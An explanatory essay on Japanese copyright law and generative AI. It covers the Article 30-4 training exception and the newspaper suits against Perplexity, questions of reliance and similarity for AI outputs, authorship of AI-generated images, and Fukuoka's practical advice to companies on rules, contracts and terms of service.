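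Copyright does not protect facts, so an answer that conveys only the facts of a newspaper article in new words does not infringe. Copying the article to extract those facts may then fall under Article 30-4, unless the proviso applies. Readers still have as little reason to visit the newspaper's site as if the answer had reproduced the article's wording, so much of the harm to newspapers from zero-click search may lie outside copyright.

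This makes Yomiuri's tort claim both important and difficult. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), Japanese lawyers have long disputed whether tort law can provide damages when intellectual property law gives no claim. The Supreme Court ruled on 8 December 2011 that using a work the Copyright Act does not protect is not normally a tort unless the use harms a legally protected interest different from those the Act regulates. Yomiuri would have to persuade the court that its advertising business is such an interest.

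The US Copyright Office has also distinguished retrieval from training. According to Ota and Sasaki, in its pre-publication report of May 2025 the Office considered RAG less likely to be a transformative use when it summarizes news articles, and more likely to replace the originals in the market. The report was not final and applies American law, but its reasoning would support the Japanese newspapers' position.

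### The Principles-Code

While the suits were pending, the government worked on a voluntary code. On 21 April 2026 the newspaper association, an anti-piracy body, the software industry group BSA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association submitted papers on a draft of the code to AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), the Cabinet Office's study group on intellectual property in the AI era. Two days later the study group considered papers from book and magazine publishers, commercial broadcasters and the record industry. The electronics industry's paper went only to the group's members.

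The final text, a "Principles-Code" on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI, came out in August 2026. It calls for developers and providers to disclose information about their crawlers and the data they use for training and validation. Abe, Ikubo & Katayama explain that the code works on a "comply or explain" basis. Businesses have no legal duty to accept it, but those that do must give reasons for any part they do not follow. The firm advises companies to disclose summaries or reasonable explanations, because they could lose trade secret protection by giving too much detail.

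Information about a crawler can help a publisher block it, and information about training data can help an artist prove that a model was trained on her work. The code partly meets the manga artists' demand for transparency. It does not change Article 30-4, so a company that discloses everything may still train without permission where the article applies.

Payment depends on agreements because, as of September 2026, Japan had no statutory licensing scheme for AI training. The Agency for Cultural Affairs and the economy ministry have set up a forum where rights holders and developers can discuss licensing. The AI Promotion Act, the framework law that took effect in 2025, has no rules on intellectual property.

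### What a court or the legislature could settle

To settle the disagreement about purpose, a court would need to rule on training itself. A suit against a studio that had fine-tuned a model on an illustrator's characters but had not yet generated any would be an ideal test, because the court could not avoid the question by ruling on the outputs. Courts may rule on the purpose of retrieval in the Perplexity cases, but such a ruling would not address much of Matsushita's argument.

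It is also for the courts to decide whether the proviso protects ordinary sales or only income from non-enjoyment uses, but the Perplexity cases may end before a judge reaches that question. According to Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, the newspapers must first prove infringement, Perplexity may then invoke Article 30-4, and the newspapers may reply with the proviso. If the court finds an enjoyment purpose, it does not need to interpret the proviso. It could also dispose of some claims by finding that the relevant copying took place abroad.

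Lawful access and opt-outs are mainly questions for the legislature. A court could treat getting round a paywall or a robots.txt file as part of the "manner of the use" under the proviso, and could test the subcommittee's inference that a block may suggest a future database. But reading a general condition into Article 30-4 that the text does not contain would be a large step. An amendment could add one, as the British, EU and Singaporean rules on access show.

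Fukuoka's published views on the question of purpose are closer to the subcommittee's than to Matsushita's. In 2023 he treated an enjoyment purpose as a limit on training. He took neither side on the proviso, since both camps accept his database example. In his 2023 newsletters, he doesn't discuss pirated copies or treat retrieval as a separate stage. Only Ota and Sasaki express doubts about Japan's lack of a lawful-access rule.

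## Infringement by prompts and outputs, and Fukuoka's advice to companies

Many companies never train a model, but their staff paste material into ChatGPT and publish the output. Most of Fukuoka's practical advice is for these companies.

### Prompts

A prompt may contain someone else's article, picture or prompt, and Fukuoka considers that a prompt may itself be a copyrighted work. Sending such material to an AI service usually copies it, so the user needs permission or a copyright exception.

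Fukuoka wrote in April 2023 that a prompt usually contains too little material for information analysis, so the outcome tends to depend on whether the user has an enjoyment purpose. For example, he wrote, a user who enters a picture or the name of a favourite character to get new pictures of it may have such a purpose. He added that the proviso to Article 30-4 could also apply to some prompts, but gave no example.

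Uploading the character's picture copies a work, while typing the character's name normally does not, because a name alone is too short to be a work. The user therefore needs no copyright exception to type the name, but it can later be used as evidence that the output relies on the character.

The Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body, publishes a model guideline on generative AI for organisations to adapt. It starts from the opposite presumption, that merely entering someone else's work does not in principle infringe copyright, though it may if the user wants output identical or similar to that work. Fukuoka quoted this passage in his February 2024 slides without saying how it fits his own analysis.

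In the 2024 guidance, the subcommittee agreed with the association that Article 30-4 can cover the input. It reasoned that an AI system analyses the prompt to generate something, so the input can count as information analysis. However, a user who enters a work to obtain something similar also has an enjoyment purpose and loses the exception. The subcommittee did not explain how a single picture amounts to a large quantity of information.

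The disagreement rarely changes the result, because Article 30-4 also covers other uses without an enjoyment purpose. Under both readings, an employee should be allowed to paste a magazine article into a prompt to extract its sales figures, but not to get a lightly reworded version for the company's blog. A summary for colleagues who would otherwise have read the article is a harder case, because it depends on how much of the author's expression she wants to keep.

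In September 2026 the publisher Shogakukan apologised for an illustration in its online magazine Serai.jp. Without permission, a freelancer had fed ChatGPT a portrait on display at Okayama Castle, then retouched the output and delivered it. 梅林 (2026), in *肖像画をChatGPTに読み込ませて出力→加工して納品 委託先による著作権侵害で、小学館「サライ.jp」が謝罪*, reported that the magazine acknowledged copyright infringement. Because the illustrator was a freelancer, a rule that bound only Shogakukan's employees would not have prevented this.

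### Similarity and reliance

An output infringes only if it is similar to an earlier work and relies on it. Fukuoka and colleagues apply the same test of similarity to AI output as to human work, and so does the subcommittee. Under a 2001 Supreme Court judgment, a later work is similar if people can directly perceive in it the essential features of the earlier work's expression. It is not enough for the two to share a style or expression so commonplace that anyone might have used it.

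Reliance is more difficult. A human illustrator relies on a drawing if she has seen it and worked from it. But someone who uses an image generator may never have seen the drawing that the output resembles, even though the developer used it for training. In 2023 Fukuoka reported two views on this without choosing between them. One is that the drawing survives in the model only as fragments, which are mere ideas, so there is no reliance. The other is that the drawing's presence in the training data is enough to establish reliance.

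The subcommittee came close to adopting the second view. If the training data included the work, a court would normally presume reliance, even if the user did not know the work. The user can rebut this by showing that the model cannot output the work's creative expression, for instance because of a filter. That will be hard to show in a lawsuit over an output that closely resembles the work. According to one opinion in a footnote, such safeguards should only show that the user was not negligent and should not rebut the presumption of reliance.

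Yasuyuki Echi also rejects the argument about fragments in *AIによるコンテンツ生成と依拠性*, which he wrote before seeing the guidance. He starts from the reasons for requiring reliance. Copyright has no public register like the one for patents, so creators cannot check whether a similar work already exists, and the law protects those who create independently. Someone who works from an existing work saves the cost of creating it and can undercut its author. Echi concludes that reliance depends on where the later work actually came from, regardless of what its maker knew, so someone who photocopies a book without reading it still relies on it.

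On this basis, he argues that turning a picture into numerical parameters changes its form mechanically but doesn't turn its expression into an idea. Even if only ideas remained, the system would have extracted them from the picture itself. A very close resemblance between the output and the picture also shows that the picture's influence mattered, even if it was one among millions and barely affected the parameters.

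Echi discusses an opposing argument by the legal scholar Ryuta Hirashima, who would generally find reliance only if the prompt itself refers to the work, because users cannot directly control the mathematical process inside a model. Echi replies that a publisher cannot control how its author writes either, yet it relies indirectly on any work the author copied.

This answers the question of reliance well, but it means a user can infringe the copyright in a picture she has never seen. Echi recognises the problem and suggests that courts could apply the similarity test strictly or refuse some injunctions as an abuse of rights.

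He and the subcommittee differ most clearly when the user knows the work but the training data did not include it:

| Did the user know the work? | Was it in the training data? | The subcommittee | Echi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reliance | Reliance, unless the work did not contribute to the output |
| No | Yes | Reliance presumed, but the user can rebut it | Reliance inferred from very close resemblance, but the user can rebut it |
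| Yes | No | Reliance | Usually no reliance, unless the user gave very detailed instructions |
| No | No | No reliance | No reliance |

### A character in the style of Pokémon

One of Fukuoka's examples is a prompt asking for a character in the style of Pokémon. An employee might type it to create a mascot for a company leaflet.

If the output shares only a general look with the Pokémon characters, there is no similarity and the company does not infringe copyright, whatever the employee typed. If it has Pikachu's recognisable face, ears and tail, the next question is reliance.

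Fukuoka notes that the employee has not entered a Pokémon picture, but the words in the prompt may still lead the model to draw on Pokémon images in its training data. He thinks this makes reliance easier to establish. The subcommittee is firmer and gives entering a work's title or a similar proper noun as an example of reliance by a user who knows the work.

Echi considers a model whose training data contained no pictures of Pikachu. If the user describes a squirrel-like yellow creature with round red cheeks, a lightning-shaped tail and black-tipped ears, and keeps adding details, the user is using the AI as a tool to copy Pikachu. If the user types only "Pikachu", Echi is inclined to treat any resemblance as a coincidence. The coincidence argument should seldom help the employee, because a general image model has probably been trained on pictures of such a famous character.

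Individuals may generate and download such a picture for private use, although they lose this protection if they post it online. Fukuoka and colleagues add that the private-use exception does not cover an employee who generates the picture for the employer's business. The company may therefore infringe copyright before it publishes anything.

A different exception, Article 30-3, may cover what a company generates internally while it considers using a work. In its July 2024 checklist, the Agency for Cultural Affairs explains that this exception applies only if the company plans to get the rights holder's permission. For example, a company could generate trial designs of Pikachu if it planned to license the character, but not if it wanted to use the character as a mascot without paying.

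The rights holder can seek an injunction without proving fault, and can ask for the infringing pictures to be destroyed. Damages require intent or negligence. In April 2023 Fukuoka thought courts would probably not award damages against users, because users normally cannot know what is in the training data. He and his co-authors later made exceptions for users who deliberately ask for something similar to an existing work, or who use the output knowing it is someone's work. The employee could say he wanted only the style, but this defence becomes very weak once he recognises Pikachu and prints the leaflet anyway.

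The subcommittee thought a court could order even a user who was not at fault to pay a reasonable licence fee as unjust enrichment. It also assessed fault separately for generation and later use, so a company that innocently generates a picture may be at fault if it keeps using the picture after a complaint.

Fukuoka separately warns that using a picture that resembles a registered trade mark for the same or similar goods or services probably infringes the mark, although generating the picture does not. The company should therefore search for trade marks before it uses the mascot.

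### When the AI provider is liable

The user is normally the infringer. Fukuoka and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that a provider might also be responsible in special circumstances, if a court considers that it took part in the infringement. They did not specify those circumstances.

The subcommittee said that a developer or provider is more likely to be liable if its system frequently produces infringing output, or if it knows that near-copies are likely and does nothing to prevent them. Safeguards reduce the risk, and a provider with reasonable ones is unlikely to be liable if its system produces a Pikachu only because the user tried to get one. The subcommittee also recorded an opinion that a provider might sometimes be the one who physically generates the output, in which case safeguards would not change its position as the infringer.

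If the provider is liable and further infringement is likely, the court can order it to take preventive measures, such as blocking certain prompts. Such an order is far more useful to a rights holder than suing users one by one. Matsushita's argument that rights holders can protect themselves by suing over outputs therefore depends heavily on how readily courts hold providers liable.

### Who owns the mascot

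If the mascot is instead original and a competitor copies it, whether the company can object depends on whether a human created it. According to the prevailing view, which Fukuoka follows, copyright requires a person's creative intent and creative contribution. A simple instruction normally shows neither, so nobody owns the output and anyone may use it. Copyright may arise if the user has a particular image in mind and puts time and effort into the prompts to produce it. Fukuoka advises creators who work with AI to record the process so that they can prove their contribution.

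The subcommittee does not treat effort alone as enough for authorship. Detailed instructions count if they specify creative expression, but a long prompt that contains only ideas does not help. The number of attempts does not establish authorship by itself, though repeatedly examining the output and revising the prompt may. Simply choosing the best of several pictures normally does not. If a person retouches the output creatively, copyright normally covers only the parts that person added or changed. A useful record would therefore show what the user changed and why, and how long the work took.

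In November 2025, Japanese police referred a man to prosecutors for reproducing images that someone else had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The police concluded that the maker, who said he had given detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, owned copyright in the images. According to Chambers, which relied on news reports, this seems to have been the first time that Japanese investigators treated AI output as copyrighted material, and no court had yet done so. Under the subcommittee's approach, the number of prompts matters less than what they specified and how the maker revised them.

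A civil suit now raises the same question. The Osaka company Sai makes pictures of hair models with ChatGPT and other tools and sells them for 1,000 to 25,000 yen each. About 4,000 salons use them. Sai is suing a salon in Chiba for 26 million yen, alleging that it reworked one of Sai's pictures with AI and posted the result online, according to 関西テレビ's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI “AI著作物”で前例なき裁判 文学賞も席巻 突きつけられた深刻な問い*, broadcast on 16 September 2026. The salon says that its own AI picture is similar by chance and that Sai has no copyright in an AI-generated image.

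Sai's president told the broadcaster that he specifies the picture's purpose and mood, the model's age, sex and origin, and the hair colour. On their own, these instructions sound more like ideas than expression. Sai's case would be stronger if it had records of later revisions that shaped the particular picture. Sai would also have to prove reliance, which should be easy if the salon uploaded Sai's picture and much harder if it did not.

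### Rules, contracts and terms of service

Fukuoka ended his April 2023 newsletter by warning that a company that needlessly bans generative AI may lose productivity and become less competitive. He therefore recommended rules that let employees use it properly.

His February 2024 talk explains how to set such rules when the law is unclear. Legal risk is only one of the risks a business faces, and it is often uncertain. He proposed that companies take stronger measures where the risk is greater. For the mascot, this might mean light checks on sketches for an internal meeting and a thorough search for similar characters before the company prints the mascot on packaging. Besides complying with the law, companies can use internal guidelines, approval procedures, staff training and contracts.

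The talk included extracts from OpenAI's terms at the time, which show why contracts matter. The customer guaranteed that it had all the rights needed to submit its input, so OpenAI did not take on the risk that the customer lacked them. As between the two parties, the customer owned the output, and OpenAI assigned to it whatever rights OpenAI had, "if any". If the employee's simple prompt created no copyright, this clause gives the company nothing to enforce against a competitor who copies the mascot.

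In 2025 Fukuoka produced a checklist for reading such terms, intended for schools but mostly usable by companies. He first points out that the terms of one service may be spread over several documents, including general terms, a privacy policy and rules for particular features. The reader should then find out:

- which uses the terms prohibit;
- who owns the output and on what conditions the user may use it;
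- whether the provider trains its AI on the user's input;
- whether the provider must keep that input confidential;
- how it handles personal information;
- whether there is an age limit;
- whether users must disclose that they used AI;
- how far the provider excludes its liability;
- which country's law and courts apply.

Fukuoka's 2024 list for businesses included indemnities, but his 2025 list omits them. A company using the 2025 list should add them, because a provider's promise to cover infringement claims may be worth more to the company than owning the output.

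Fukuoka also supplies a prompt for having a chatbot review the terms. For each point, the chatbot must extract the relevant clause, summarise it and note what users should watch for, as well as link to its sources and mark anything unclear. He demonstrated the method by having ChatGPT review the terms of Google's Gemini, and warned that the chatbot might invent things. The extracts and links make it easier to check the answer against the original terms, but someone still has to do so.

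The Agency's checklist for business users includes much of the same advice, such as setting internal rules, training staff and reading the terms. It adds that a company should search the internet for similar text or images before using an output, and plan in advance how it would respond to an infringement. A company that licenses the output to others as a copyright work should explain that AI was involved and whether copyright is likely to exist.

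The Agency also recommends keeping prompts, and for more reasons than Fukuoka gives. Saved prompts can help show that the company did not rely on an existing work and that a person contributed creatively. They can also hurt the company, since a prompt containing the word "Pokémon" would be useful evidence for the other side. This is a good reason to tell employees not to name existing characters in their prompts.

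### What creators get from this advice

Fukuoka's advice mostly helps companies that use AI and does little for the people, such as illustrators, whose work AI imitates. His specific advice to creators, to record their process, is for those who use AI themselves.

The second half of the Agency's checklist is more useful to the illustrator. She can support a claim of reliance by showing that the user entered her drawing or its title, had the opportunity to see her work, or obtained a very similar picture. She does not have to prove that the developer trained on her drawing. The Agency also offers free consultations with lawyers.

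Fukuoka's nearest answer is in his 2024 talk, where he says the purpose of AI governance is to increase AI's benefits while keeping its harms to an acceptable level. He does not say how much of the benefit creators should receive. His advice still gives creators some protection, because a company that keeps other people's pictures out of its prompts is less likely to copy those pictures. It does not help an illustrator who loses commissions to lawful imitations of her style.

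Ryo Shimanami, a Kobe University professor who sat on the subcommittee, told Kansai Television that something is wrong with a legal system under which people in the creative industries cannot make a living. He also warned that rights that are too strong could stop people from using a valuable technology.

Fukuoka's call for a combination of tools suggests that some protection may come from outside copyright. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held that the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity, can cover a voice. But it rejected the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's demand that TikTok's operator remove AI videos imitating him, according to TBS NEWS DIG's *【速報】声が「パブリシティ権」の保護対象と認める判決 津田健次郎さんの訴え退けるも東京地裁が初判断 TikTok運営会社に生成AI動画の削除求めた訴訟*. The ruling is more useful to performers than to illustrators, whose style is much harder to treat as part of their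 identity.
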